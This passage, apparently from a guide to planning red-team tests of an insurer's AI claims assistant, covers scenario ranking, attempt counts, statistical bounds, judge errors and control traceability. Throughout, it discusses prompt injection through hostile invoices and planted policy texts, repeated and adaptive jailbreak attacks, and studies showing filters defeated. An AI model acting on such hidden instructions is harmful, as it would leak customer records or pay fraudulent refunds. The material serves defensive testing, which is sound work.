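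*SkillVetBench* (2026) examined malicious "skills", add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. Average CVSS 4.0 scores ranged from 1.84 for skills that expose data to 4.54 for those that corrupt an agent's memory, and four of the six categories averaged below Medium. The paper argues that CVSS misses harm that comes through instructions, and it proposes its own scale. But scores on the dimension it emphasises most, how far a skill contributes to a chain of attacks, range only from 1.80 to 2.19 on a scale from 0 to 3, so a new scale can separate scenarios as poorly as an old one.

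### The case for keeping CVSS

Nagaraja and Bahsi accept that CVSS separates individual attacks on language models poorly, but they think the mistake is scoring attacks individually, so they score the whole route from first foothold to final harm. The easiest step sets the exploitability if an attacker can choose between several, and the hardest sets it if the attacker needs them all. They add the impact only at the end of the route, to avoid counting the same harm at intermediate steps as well.

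In the healthcare assistant example, the five ways to gain control of the model's input have exploitability scores from 2.07 to 3.89. The attacker takes the easiest, which scores 3.89. Injecting the instructions also scores 3.89, so the whole route does too. A high loss of integrity brings the route's total score to 7.5. Strong login checks reduce the exploitability of a stolen account from 2.84 to 1.23, but the route's total stays the same because the attacker can still use the easiest method. Scoring the stolen account alone would have made the defence look more useful than it is.

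They also have practical reasons for using CVSS: security teams already use it, published flaws come with scores that a planner can reuse, and alternatives such as DREAD lack that link to real cases. These are good reasons for an insurer whose security department already ranks repairs by CVSS, because the same developers will have to divide their time between the claims assistant's flaws and all the others.

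Scores still bunch together when whole routes are scored. Direct and indirect prompt injection both get 3.89 in this analysis, even though they call for different defences. Nagaraja and Bahsi also give each of their three final harms an impact of 3.60, so corrupted medical advice, leaked health records and loss of access differ only in how easy they are to cause. Equal impact scores may be fair for a hospital, where any of the three could be disastrous, but they would remove the distinction that matters most to the insurer.

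CVSS is therefore more useful to the insurer after the exercise, when passing findings to developers, than before it. The planner needs to rank five scenarios for one application, and the people who would bear the losses can judge the severity of each scenario more directly.

### When severity should come first

Under a severity-first rule, the planner sorts by severity and uses likelihood only to break ties. The order becomes S3, S2, S1, S5, S4. Renumbering the scale cannot change this order because the rule doesn't multiply the scores.

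The rule works best when the worst outcomes are irreversible. The insurer can recover from a hundred wrongful refunds, but it cannot take back a customer's bank details once they have been sent to a stranger. The rule also suits new applications, where estimates of likelihood are mostly guesswork. Severity is usually easier to judge, because a claims manager or lawyer can assess the consequences of a leaked record without knowing anything about language models.

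The rule can rank likely scenarios too low, and this affects S1 most. The insurer estimates that refund fraud (S1) is about ten times as likely within a year as S2. Unless a leaked record is more than ten times as bad as the fraud, S1 has the higher expected loss, yet the rule puts it third. A strict version of the rule could also use up testing days on a catastrophe that is barely possible while a common problem goes untested. Managers may also learn that a severity of 5 gets a scenario tested and start awarding 5s too freely.

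The insurer can limit these drawbacks by reserving a minimum amount of testing for any scenario with a likelihood of 4 or more. It can also ask for a one-sentence justification for each score of 5. If it later collects reliable figures on refund fraud, it should compare refund scenarios by expected loss and keep ranking the leaks by severity first. The number of attempts for each scenario is a separate decision, because the scenario ranked first may need fewer attempts than the one ranked third.

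### How little is known about the control

A test is most useful when nobody knows what it will find. Severity and likelihood scores do not measure this, so the planner can add a third score for how little is known about the controls on the route. A 1 means somebody has recently tested the controls under similar conditions, and a 5 means nobody has tested them.

This matters most for S2. The insurer gave it a likelihood of only 2 because C2 should prevent it. But suppose nobody at the insurer has seen a test of C2, which an outside firm's software enforces. The low rating then assumes that C2 works, which is what the test is meant to check. If C2 doesn't work, the likelihood might be 4 or 5. A stranger's record could also be exposed through memory that outlasts a session, and the memory wipe meant to prevent this (C6) is also untested. S2 therefore scores 5 for uncertainty.

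For S3, the developers have checked that C4 blocks unlisted addresses, and everyone knows that it does not inspect what goes to listed ones. The remaining question is whether C1 catches the hostile invoice, so S3 scores 3 for uncertainty. The planner still ranks scenarios by severity first, but now breaks ties by uncertainty before likelihood.

| Scenario | Severity | Likelihood | Uncertainty about controls | Place by product | Place by severity, then likelihood | Place by severity, then uncertainty |
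|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| S2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4= | 2 | 1 |
| S3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| S4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4= | 5 | 5 |
| S5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

S2, which tied for last under multiplication, now ranks first. The planner should not multiply the three scores together, because that would bring back the original problem and add another guess.

A high uncertainty score justifies a test only if the test could settle the question. When the insurer already knows that a control is missing, it learns more by fixing the gap than by proving it exists. For instance, no control checks the content of email to listed garages, and the developers could start adding one before the exercise begins.

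Uncertainty also changes faster than the other two scores. If the testers spend the first two days on C2 and find that it holds up well, S2 drops to a 1 or 2 and S3 moves to the top. The plan should therefore name somebody who may reorder the remaining tests each evening, and require a written reason for each change.

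## Deciding how many attempts each test needs

The ranked list determines which scenarios the insurer's team tests first, but not how many times to try each one. Since the claims assistant can respond differently to the same document, one blocked attempt shows only that the control doesn't always fail.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. What remains is the attacker's chance of getting through at least once:

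- Chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success (p) and the attacker makes 50 attempts (k), the chance that they all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, even though it is no more effective on each attempt.

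The same formula gives the team's own chance of finding a weakness. To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once, the testers need 59 attempts if it works one time in twenty, and 149 if it works one time in fifty.

A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts behind it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first method had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, while the rival had one. With 392 responses, an attack with a 1% chance per response would succeed 98% of the time. When the researchers sent one model unmodified requests 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once, more than most of the specialised jailbreaks had achieved on that model in an earlier study. An insurer comparing two suppliers'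 figures should check that both used the same number of attempts per request.

### What a clean run supports

If all n attempts fail, the attack's true success rate could still be above zero. Testers usually rule out any rate that would give less than a 5% chance of n failures in a row. The highest remaining rate is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the highest remaining rate is about 3/n.

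If 300 attempts find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the exact requirement at 299 attempts and traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the chance that this particular assistant's failure rate is below 1%.

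A success rate of 1% may still be too high, because a fraudster who sends a hundred invoices would have a 63% chance of at least one success. If somebody reads the alert on unusual tool use (C5) and blocks the sender after 20 invoices, the chance falls to 18%. The bound the insurer needs therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker gets, which is another reason to test C5 carefully.

If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the upper bound rises only to about 1.6%, but the insurer now knows that the control can fail. If that attempt leaked a customer record, the single failure may be enough for the insurer to make its decision.

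### Similar attempts count for less

The formulas assume independent attempts, but red teams rarely produce them. A tester usually writes a few documents and then runs each one repeatedly or changes some of the wording. If the assistant resists one version, it will probably resist near-copies of that version too, so they add less information than new documents would.

Statisticians correct for correlation between similar attempts with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar attempts and ρ is the correlation within a group. Suppose the testers make 300 attempts in 30 groups of 10, with a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so the 300 attempts count as about 81 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3.7% instead of 1%.

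Kaur points out that this calculation is a shortcut. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which lets each group have its own success rate and gives a bound of about 2.3% with the same numbers. Under either method, new documents give the team more information than repeated attempts on the same ones. A hundred documents tried three times each would count as about 188 attempts, although someone would have to write the other 70 documents. If some attempts succeed, the team can estimate the correlation from its own results. If none do, it has to assume a value and state it.

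Some repetition is still necessary to catch documents that work only occasionally. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) used 384 different attacks and ran each one 50 times. The standard formula for estimating a proportion to within five percentage points gives 384, and the researchers stopped at 50 repeats because more hardly changed the estimates. That design, which needs 19,200 attempts, suits somebody who wants to measure each attack's success rate. An insurer that can make fewer attempts and mainly wants to know whether anything gets through should use them to try a wider variety of attacks.

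A test report must also specify whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites the published results for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced at least one response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than the refusal. Readers can therefore estimate the rate per prompt (95% confidence interval 0.33% to 3.09%), but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

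### When the judge makes mistakes

Teams with hundreds of results to mark often use an automated judge, a program (usually another language model) that labels each attempt a success or a failure. If the judge misses some successes, the upper bound on the success rate is higher. For a judge that detects 80% of successes, 300 attempts all labelled failures support a bound of 1% ÷ 0.8, or 1.25%. If it detects only half, the bound is 2%.

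False alarms distort the rate in the other direction. Chouldechova and colleagues combine the two errors in one formula:

- Expected recorded rate = share of real successes recognised × true rate + share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)

In one example, attackers succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It records a success rate of 60% for one system and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistake on each. When success rates are low, false alarms can outnumber real successes. If the true rate is 0.5% and the judge recognises 80% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures, about five in six of the flagged results are mistakes. People can check the flagged results quickly, but missed successes are more dangerous because nobody looks at them again.

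The insurer can avoid the problem for the wrongful refund (S1) and the two record leaks (S2 and S3) by checking the tool logs and the replies for the invented records. For disclosed system instructions (S4), the team could give the judge 50 replies known to contain parts of the instructions, count how many it flags, and adjust the bound. Claims handlers mark the advice about cover (S5) themselves.

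### How success grows with repeated attempts on agents

In published tests on agents, repeating an attack raised its success rate, though usually by less than the formula predicts. An early example is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government standards institute NIST. It describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers hid instructions in data the agent would read and tried to make it do five tasks, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's files. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25 attempts.

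Developers have since begun to publish such figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat reported figures for two earlier Claude models. Anthropic published others in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The last column below shows the formula's result for the average single-attempt rate.

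| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong injections (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
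| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injections (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, same test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The predictions are too high because an average mixes easy targets with hard ones. If half the scenarios never fail and the other half fail 10% of the time, the average is 5%, and the formula predicts that 99% of scenarios will fail at least once in a hundred attempts. The real figure is about 50%, because the first half never fail. The planner should therefore apply the formula to one scenario at a time. CAISI also recommends looking at each task separately, partly because file theft had a low success rate but would do far more damage than a harmless email.

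Only the last three rows come from the same test, and even they aren't fully comparable. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but its rivals' public services may have included some.

Results also depend on what the agent does. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment, while the graphical-interface attacks reached a 57.1% success rate after 200 attempts, even with safeguards on.

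The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on that model's browser agents in 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but it is weaker than the headline suggests because, by the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

The calculations so far apply only to the attacks the team tried. A real attacker who fails will try something different, and testing a fixed list of known attacks doesn't reproduce that.

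In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For one defence, the success rate rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96%. Four of the 12 were filters that inspect text for attacks, much like the insurer's C1. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these filters and 71% of the time against the fourth. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

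CAISI found a similar gap. The strongest existing attack on its Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest one that red teamers developed for that model succeeded 81%. The red teamers developed their attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so they hadn't simply tuned the attacks to the test. The attacks also worked in three environments they weren't designed for.

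A low average can also hide a few very effective attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long competition in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and just over 3% succeeded. The organisers built a benchmark from the data, and its attacks succeeded almost every time against every agent they tested. A criminal who can obtain attacks that already work can therefore expect to succeed far more often than 3% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later competition with more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models, in which at least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones.

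These tests may be harsher than real attacks. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and let some of them see a filter's confidence score. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers risk detection with each attempt and usually can't practise on the target. In Anthropic's coding test, an automated attacker trained against earlier models got 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With additional safeguards, 0.18% of attempts succeeded, across four scenarios.

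The insurer is more exposed than Anthropic's argument implies, because anybody can practise on the claims assistant by submitting small claims and reading the replies. The plan should therefore include both a fixed set of attempts and adaptive campaigns, in which a tester sees each result and changes approach.

Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred adaptive attempts, each based on the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial needs a different tester or a fresh start, with no shared notes. One such campaign can still provide strong evidence. Suppose it would break a weak system 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. If it fails, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine. If it would also break a sound system 85% of the time, they fall by a factor of only 1.5.

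Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and a team has to measure its own. The usual method is a positive control, a test on something known to be vulnerable. The scope already allows some tests with C1 switched off. If the testers can't obtain a wrongful refund even from a weakened copy, their failure against the full set of controls is only weak evidence that those controls work.

### Manual and automated testing

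Skilled people remain better at finding new kinds of attack. On a selected set of defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants succeeded in 100%. The human figure combines the results of a competition with more than 500 entrants, so three hired testers should not expect to match it.

People are also slow. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports on 20 people who tried to make a model produce stereotypes in 45-minute sessions. They made 82 attempts, about four each, and reported high mental effort. Reviewers could not decide whether 14 of the attempts had succeeded. At that pace, 1,000 attempts would take about 180 hours, or most of the time the insurer's three testers have.

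Automated tools make large numbers of attempts practical. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) concludes that manual testing is costly and hard to scale, while automation gives wider and more frequent coverage. If each attempt takes two minutes, a tool can make 1,000 in about 33 hours without supervision. Automation saves less time if people then have to check the judge's verdicts.

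Automated attackers are also inconsistent. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which language models attacked the same vulnerable computer system. The weakest model fully succeeded in 25% of runs and the strongest in 85%. With the weakest, a team would need 11 runs for a 95% chance of confirming a real flaw. Another model succeeded in only 56% of runs but was more inventive than the strongest, taking 98 different paths in 100 runs, which makes it more useful for finding unknown routes.

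For the claims assistant, the testers could write the documents and run adaptive campaigns while a tool repeats the prepared attempts. When a campaign succeeds, the tool can rerun that attack to measure how often it works. The testers can use the same set of attempts to retest after fixes.

### Dividing 1,000 attempts

Suppose the model provider's reply and the budget allow 1,000 prepared attempts, apart from the adaptive campaigns. An equal split would give each scenario 200 attempts and a bound of 1.5%. The planner instead moves 140 attempts from S4 and 60 from S5 to the two scenarios in which a customer's record leaks, because the insurer can't undo that harm.

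| Scenario | Attempts | Bound if all are independent | Bound in groups of ten with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 Record emailed to an outsider | 300 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| S2 Customer obtains another's record | 300 | 1.0% | 3.4% if only 200 remain after a supplier's outage; otherwise 2.3% |
| S1 Wrongful refund | 200 | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| S5 Wrong advice about cover | 140 | 2.1% | Not needed if the team asks 140 different questions |
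| S4 System instructions disclosed | 60 | 4.9% | 11% |

S2 has two figures because it depends on the record firm's test installation, and the insurer should know in advance what it could still claim if it lost a third of those attempts. The last column assumes that the testers have time to write only one distinct document or message per ten attempts.

Extra attempts bring diminishing returns. Going from 200 to 300 attempts lowers the independent bound by half a percentage point, while 100 more attempts for S4 would lower its bound by about three points. The uneven split makes sense only because a leaked record is much worse than leaked instructions.

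Each bound applies to all the attempts in its row combined. S1 includes hostile emailed documents and a planted policy text. If each gets 100 attempts, a clean result supports a bound of only 3% for either route alone. S5 probably won't give a clean result. If the claims handlers find 7 wrong answers in 140, the team should report an error rate of 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 10%.

### Whether a clean result gives any assurance

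Some specialists doubt that such numbers should reassure anyone. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), drawing on a workshop of researchers, officials and companies, argues that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that there are none. It says current red teaming of language models gives neither concrete assurance of safety nor quantifiable results about risk. In its view, the results are a snapshot under specific conditions, shaped by the testers' guesses about which harms matter.

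Kaur accepts much of this criticism but denies that clean results are close to worthless, arguing that their value depends on the success rates being compared. Suppose the officer wants to know whether attacks succeed 1% of the time or only 0.5%. If the attempts are independent, 300 clean ones multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 4.5. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 300 multiply the odds by less than 1.2, which is very weak evidence. Kaur concludes that no affordable number of such attempts is enough for very rare but disastrous failures, and that the owner needs other evidence.

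CSET is right that no number of attempts can show the assistant to be safe, but it goes too far in ruling out quantifiable results. Testers can make a limited quantitative claim if they state the sample size and the threat model (who attacks, by what route and with what resources). Applying that claim to real attacks is harder. Kaur notes that a clean result is not evidence about attacks unlike those in the test unless somebody can justify assuming that real attacks will resemble the tested ones. The findings of Nasr and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly.

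For S3, the insurer could write: "In 300 attempts on the recorded staging configuration, using 30 garage invoices with hidden instructions, the assistant sent no customer's record to an outsider. For invoices of these kinds, the success rate per attempt is below 2.3% with 95% confidence, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between attempts with the same invoice. Two adaptive campaigns also failed, though the same testers succeeded against a weakened copy." The officer can dispute any part of that statement, or ask for more attempts, before deciding whether the assistant may keep sending email without a person's approval.

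## Tracing each test to the control it checks

The insurer's statement about S3 gives the chief operating officer a success rate for leaked records, but it doesn't show which control stopped the attempts. If the C1 filter blocked all 300 invoices, the insurer has learned a lot about that filter but nothing about the list of permitted recipients (C4). A traceability matrix is a table that keeps these results separate by linking each requirement and control to the tests that check it, and each test to its result.

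### From requirement to retest

Each chain in the matrix starts with a goal the insurer must meet and ends with proof that a repair worked. This chain is for the wrongful refund (S1), and its result is invented.

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | No customer receives more than €200 on a claim until a person approves it |
| Risk | A hidden instruction in a document leads to a refund the insurer does not owe (S1) |
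| Control | C3, human approval |
| Test case | A script in place of the model orders two refunds of €150 on one invented claim; C3 should hold the second |
| Evidence | Tool log, approval queue and payment simulator's record, with the configuration |
| Verdict | Failed: both orders reached the simulator |
| Finding | C3 checks each refund separately and ignores earlier refunds on the same claim |
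| Fix | C3 adds up all refunds on a claim |
| Retest | The same test, then refunds split three ways and over several days |

A team that started from the control could easily miss this flaw, because it would order one refund of €350, see C3 hold it and record a success. A tester who starts from the requirement has a reason to try two smaller refunds, because the requirement concerns the total a customer receives.

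The evidence has to be good enough for somebody else to reach the same verdict. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends that each finding include the steps that reproduce it and how often it recurred when the team repeated those steps.

People need to read the matrix in both directions. Reading forwards from the requirements, the officer can see which ones nobody has tested. Reading backwards from a failed test, a developer can see which requirement may not be met and how urgent the repair is. A test that leads back to no requirement is either a waste of time or a sign that somebody forgot to write the requirement down. The matrix also shows which tests to rerun after a control changes.

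### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

A preventive control stops a harmful act, a detective control reveals it, and a corrective control limits or reverses the damage. C1 to C4 are preventive and C5 is detective. The insurer can treat C6 as corrective because it removes hostile text that a session left behind. C6 is harder to classify than the others because it runs after every session, even if nothing went wrong.

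The type of control determines what the tester looks for. For a preventive control, the tester checks that the act did not happen. For C5, the tester checks that a usable warning reached somebody in time, which the team can measure properly only with the defenders' help. For a corrective control, the tester examines the system afterwards. The AI Exchange, for example, recommends confirming that a deleted document has also gone from the search index and any cache. Otherwise, if an employee plants a hostile policy text and the insurer deletes it, the assistant might keep retrieving an old copy.

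Sorting the controls this way shows that the insurer has few corrective controls. It could add a way to recall payments, which would reduce the damage from S1. Nothing comparable exists for a leaked record, so S2 and S3 depend on prevention.

A control that exists only in the system instructions doesn't belong in the matrix, because the AI Exchange warns that such a control is not enforced against injection. The insurer should therefore count its €500 refund limit as a control only if the payment tool itself rejects larger amounts.

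A control can fail in its design or in its operation. C3's handling of split refunds is a design fault, because C3 worked exactly as its developers intended. If the approver accepts forty requests in ten minutes without reading them, that is an operating fault. A reviewer can often find design faults from the design documents, but operating faults show up only in tests or records. For human approval, the AI Exchange suggests testing whether urgent wording, confusion or fatigue leads people to approve requests they would normally stop.

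Before any attack, the team should confirm that each control works in ordinary use. Otherwise, as the AI Exchange points out, nobody can tell whether the attack defeated the control or the control never worked. For example, the team should check that a legitimate €350 refund request stops in the approval queue before trying a fraudulent one.

### Four verdicts

Many test reports use only "pass" and "fail", so they count a control as passing even if the attack never reached it. The insurer's plan uses four verdicts instead.

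| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The attack reached the control, which did what the test case expected | C3 puts a €350 refund in the approval queue |
| Failed | The attack reached the control, which did not do what the test case expected | C1 passes a hostile invoice to the model |
| Not exercised | The attack never reached the control | C3, after C1 has blocked the document |
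| Inconclusive | The evidence does not settle what the control did | C5, when part of the alert log is missing |

Suppose the team makes its 200 attempts at S1 with every control switched on. Half use emailed documents and half use a planted policy text. C1 inspects only the documents and blocks 94 of them. Retrieval fetches the planted text in 70 of the other 100 attempts, so the model reads hostile text in 76 attempts. The model orders five wrongful refunds, two of them above €200. C5 should raise an alert for each of the five.

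| Control | Held | Failed | Inconclusive | Not exercised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 100 |
| C3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 198 |
| C5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 195 |

Only two of the 200 attempts reached C3, and it failed in neither. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%, at 95% confidence. The 30 attempts in which retrieval missed the planted text tested neither these controls nor the model. To avoid such runs, the AI Exchange advises checking that retrieval returns a planted document before testing whether the model acts on it. It also recommends verifying that an agent under attack cannot suppress or alter its own logs, which is worth doing here because a missing log made C5's result inconclusive.

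The team also needs to decide beforehand how to turn these counts into one verdict per control. For C2 and C4, which guard against irreversible leaks, a single confirmed failure should be enough to fail the control. The AI Exchange similarly says that a team should not dismiss severe outcomes merely because it saw few of them.

The AI Exchange lets a test succeed even if the attack worked, provided that an alert and a quick response make the risk acceptable. The insurer should be stricter here. The officer may well accept the risk on those grounds, but C1's verdict should remain "failed", because somebody may later change C5 without knowing that the decision depends on it.

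A failed verdict stays open until the team retests the control. C1 missed 6 of 100 documents, so after a repair the team needs 49 independent attempts without a miss to be 95% confident that the miss rate has fallen below 6%. The retest should also include legitimate invoices, since a filter that blocked everything would otherwise pass.

### Testing the layers separately, then together

A strong first layer makes it hard to tell whether the layers behind it work. If C1 blocks nearly every document, C3 may not be tested thoroughly until a criminal gets past C1.

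The team can avoid this by starting an attack partway along its route. It can run hostile documents through C1 alone and read the filter's decisions, then switch C1 off to see how the model responds to the same documents. For C2, C3 and C4, it can replace the model with a script. This matches the AI Exchange's advice to send crafted tool calls straight to the software that checks them. The same script can use the tools in an unusual pattern to set off C5.

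Separate tests can also reveal failures that don't show in the final reply. The AI Exchange recommends querying a document index with different users' credentials, without involving the model. If the index returns passages a user isn't allowed to see, the access check has failed, even if the model would not have repeated them. Likewise, C2 fails as soon as the record system gives the assistant another customer's record.

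These tests are often quick to run. Ordinary software enforces C3's threshold and should treat the same order the same way each time, so a tester can try €199, €200, €201, €350 and a few split refunds in about an hour. Repeating each one a hundred times would add little. The person who approves the refunds is less predictable, so testing that step requires more varied cases.

The team still has to test the layers together, because separate results don't show how often an attack gets past both. Suppose the C1 filter alone misses 10% of hostile documents, and the model alone follows the instructions in 10% of them. If the two weaknesses were unrelated, 1% of hostile documents would get past both. But the same documents may get past both layers, especially if the filter is also a language model, and in the worst case the figure is 10%. For the joint test, the AI Exchange recommends sending attacks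 through the live route, with the production filters in place.

Joint tests also expose harm that occurs even when every control holds, such as the bank details emailed to a permitted garage. The matrix then contains a failed requirement beside controls that held, which means a control is missing.

### The insurer's matrix

| Scenario | C1 Input filter | C2 Access check | C3 Human approval | C4 Recipient list | C5 Alert | C6 Memory wipe |
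|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 Wrongful refund | Test | – | Test | – | Test | – |
| S2 Customer obtains another's record | – | Test | – | – | Test | – |
| S3 Record emailed to an outsider | Test | Test | – | Test | Test | – |
| S4 System instructions disclosed | Test | – | – | – | – | – |
| S5 Wrong advice about cover | – | – | – | – | – | – |

A cell contains "Test" only if a test case states what the control should do. For example, the customer's messages in S2 also pass through C1, but the team doesn't judge C1 on them because a polite request for somebody else's record may contain nothing that C1 should block.

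C3 and C4 are each tested in only one scenario. If the email service withdrew its consent and the team had to drop S3, C4 would go untested. The planner should therefore schedule C4's separate test early, using the internal mail server.

The empty row for S5 means the insurer knows of a harm and has no safeguard against it. The claims handlers' 140 questions will show how often the assistant gives wrong advice, but not whether a control works. The insurer can record the missing control as a finding before testing starts. It could require a person to approve any email that confirms cover, or have the assistant quote the policy text and refer the question to a claims handler. If it does neither, a named person has to accept the risk.

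The column for C6 is empty, so the insurer is relying on a safeguard without evidence that it works. The developers may have switched it on correctly, but the officer cannot count it in the assistant's favour. A tester could check C6 quickly by placing a marker (a harmless invented item, such as a fake claim number) in one session and looking for it in the next. The extra route already proposed for S2, in which memory carries over, would provide that test. If no requirement depends on C6, the insurer might decide that it doesn't need the control.

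### Control lists the insurer can use

Published lists of controls help a planner word requirements and notice missing controls, and they let an outside auditor compare the insurer's controls with other companies'. NIST, the US standards institute, is preparing two such lists. One is *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), and the other is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, issued as a preliminary draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). OWASP publishes the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). MITRE ATLAS lists mitigations as well as attack techniques.

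| List | Contents | Status in late 2026 | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays | Controls from a general catalogue, adapted to five uses of AI | In preparation | Organisations that already follow SP 800-53 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Security outcomes with suggested priorities | Preliminary draft of December 2025 | Agreeing requirements with managers |
| AISVS | 191 testable requirements | Version 1.0, stable | Writing test cases |
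| AICM | 247 control objectives, with audit guidelines | Version 1.1 | Dividing responsibility among suppliers |
| ATLAS mitigations | Safeguards linked to attack techniques | Available, with periodic updates | Choosing a fix after a successful attack |

An overlay is a selection of controls adapted to one kind of system. NIST plans overlays for assistants built on language models and for single agents, either of which could suit the insurer. In a January outline, NIST (2026) promised the first drafts by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and final versions in 2027 if resources allowed. But NIST's project page, updated on 20 October, lists nothing later than that outline, which covers only predictive AI. The October update changed the project's name from COSAiS after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage,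 so planners may need to search for both names. Until the drafts appear, the insurer can cite the underlying controls, such as AC-03 (access enforcement) for C2 and SI-04 (system monitoring) for C5.

The Cyber AI Profile is more general. It applies the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI and, according to the legal news site Mondaq, gives them proposed priorities from 1 to 3. These outcomes are useful for the first link of a chain, but they aren't specific enough to determine whether C3 should hold a second refund of €150. In April, NIST (2026) was still consulting on what the next draft should contain. The project's page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*.

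AISVS is the easiest to turn into tests, because OWASP intends every requirement to be verifiable. It has three levels, and Level 2 fits the claims assistant, which deals with customers and their personal data. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a testing consultancy's commentary, Beard notes that the chapter on agents covers human approval for high-impact actions and a kill switch. The insurer's C3 covers human approval, but none of its six controls can stop the assistant immediately. OWASP's identifiers can be confused with the insurer's because both begin with C. For example, OWASP's C2 is input validation, while the insurer's C2 is the access check. Including the version in OWASP's identifiers, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, prevents this confusion, and OWASP recommends it because identifiers may change between editions.

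AICM is better for working out who must give the insurer evidence. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), AICM distinguishes roles such as model provider, cloud provider, application provider and customer. The insurer can use a 320-item questionnaire to guide its own assessment or its review of a supplier.

The alliance has also mapped AICM to laws and other standards. Its *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports no gap with the EU AI Act for 50 controls, a partial gap for 112 and a full gap for 85. These figures add up to 247, the number of controls in AICM. They show how far each control has a counterpart in the Act, but not how many of the Act's duties a company would meet by adopting AICM. To find that out, a company would have to start from the Act's duties and use the mapping to see which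 controls match each one.

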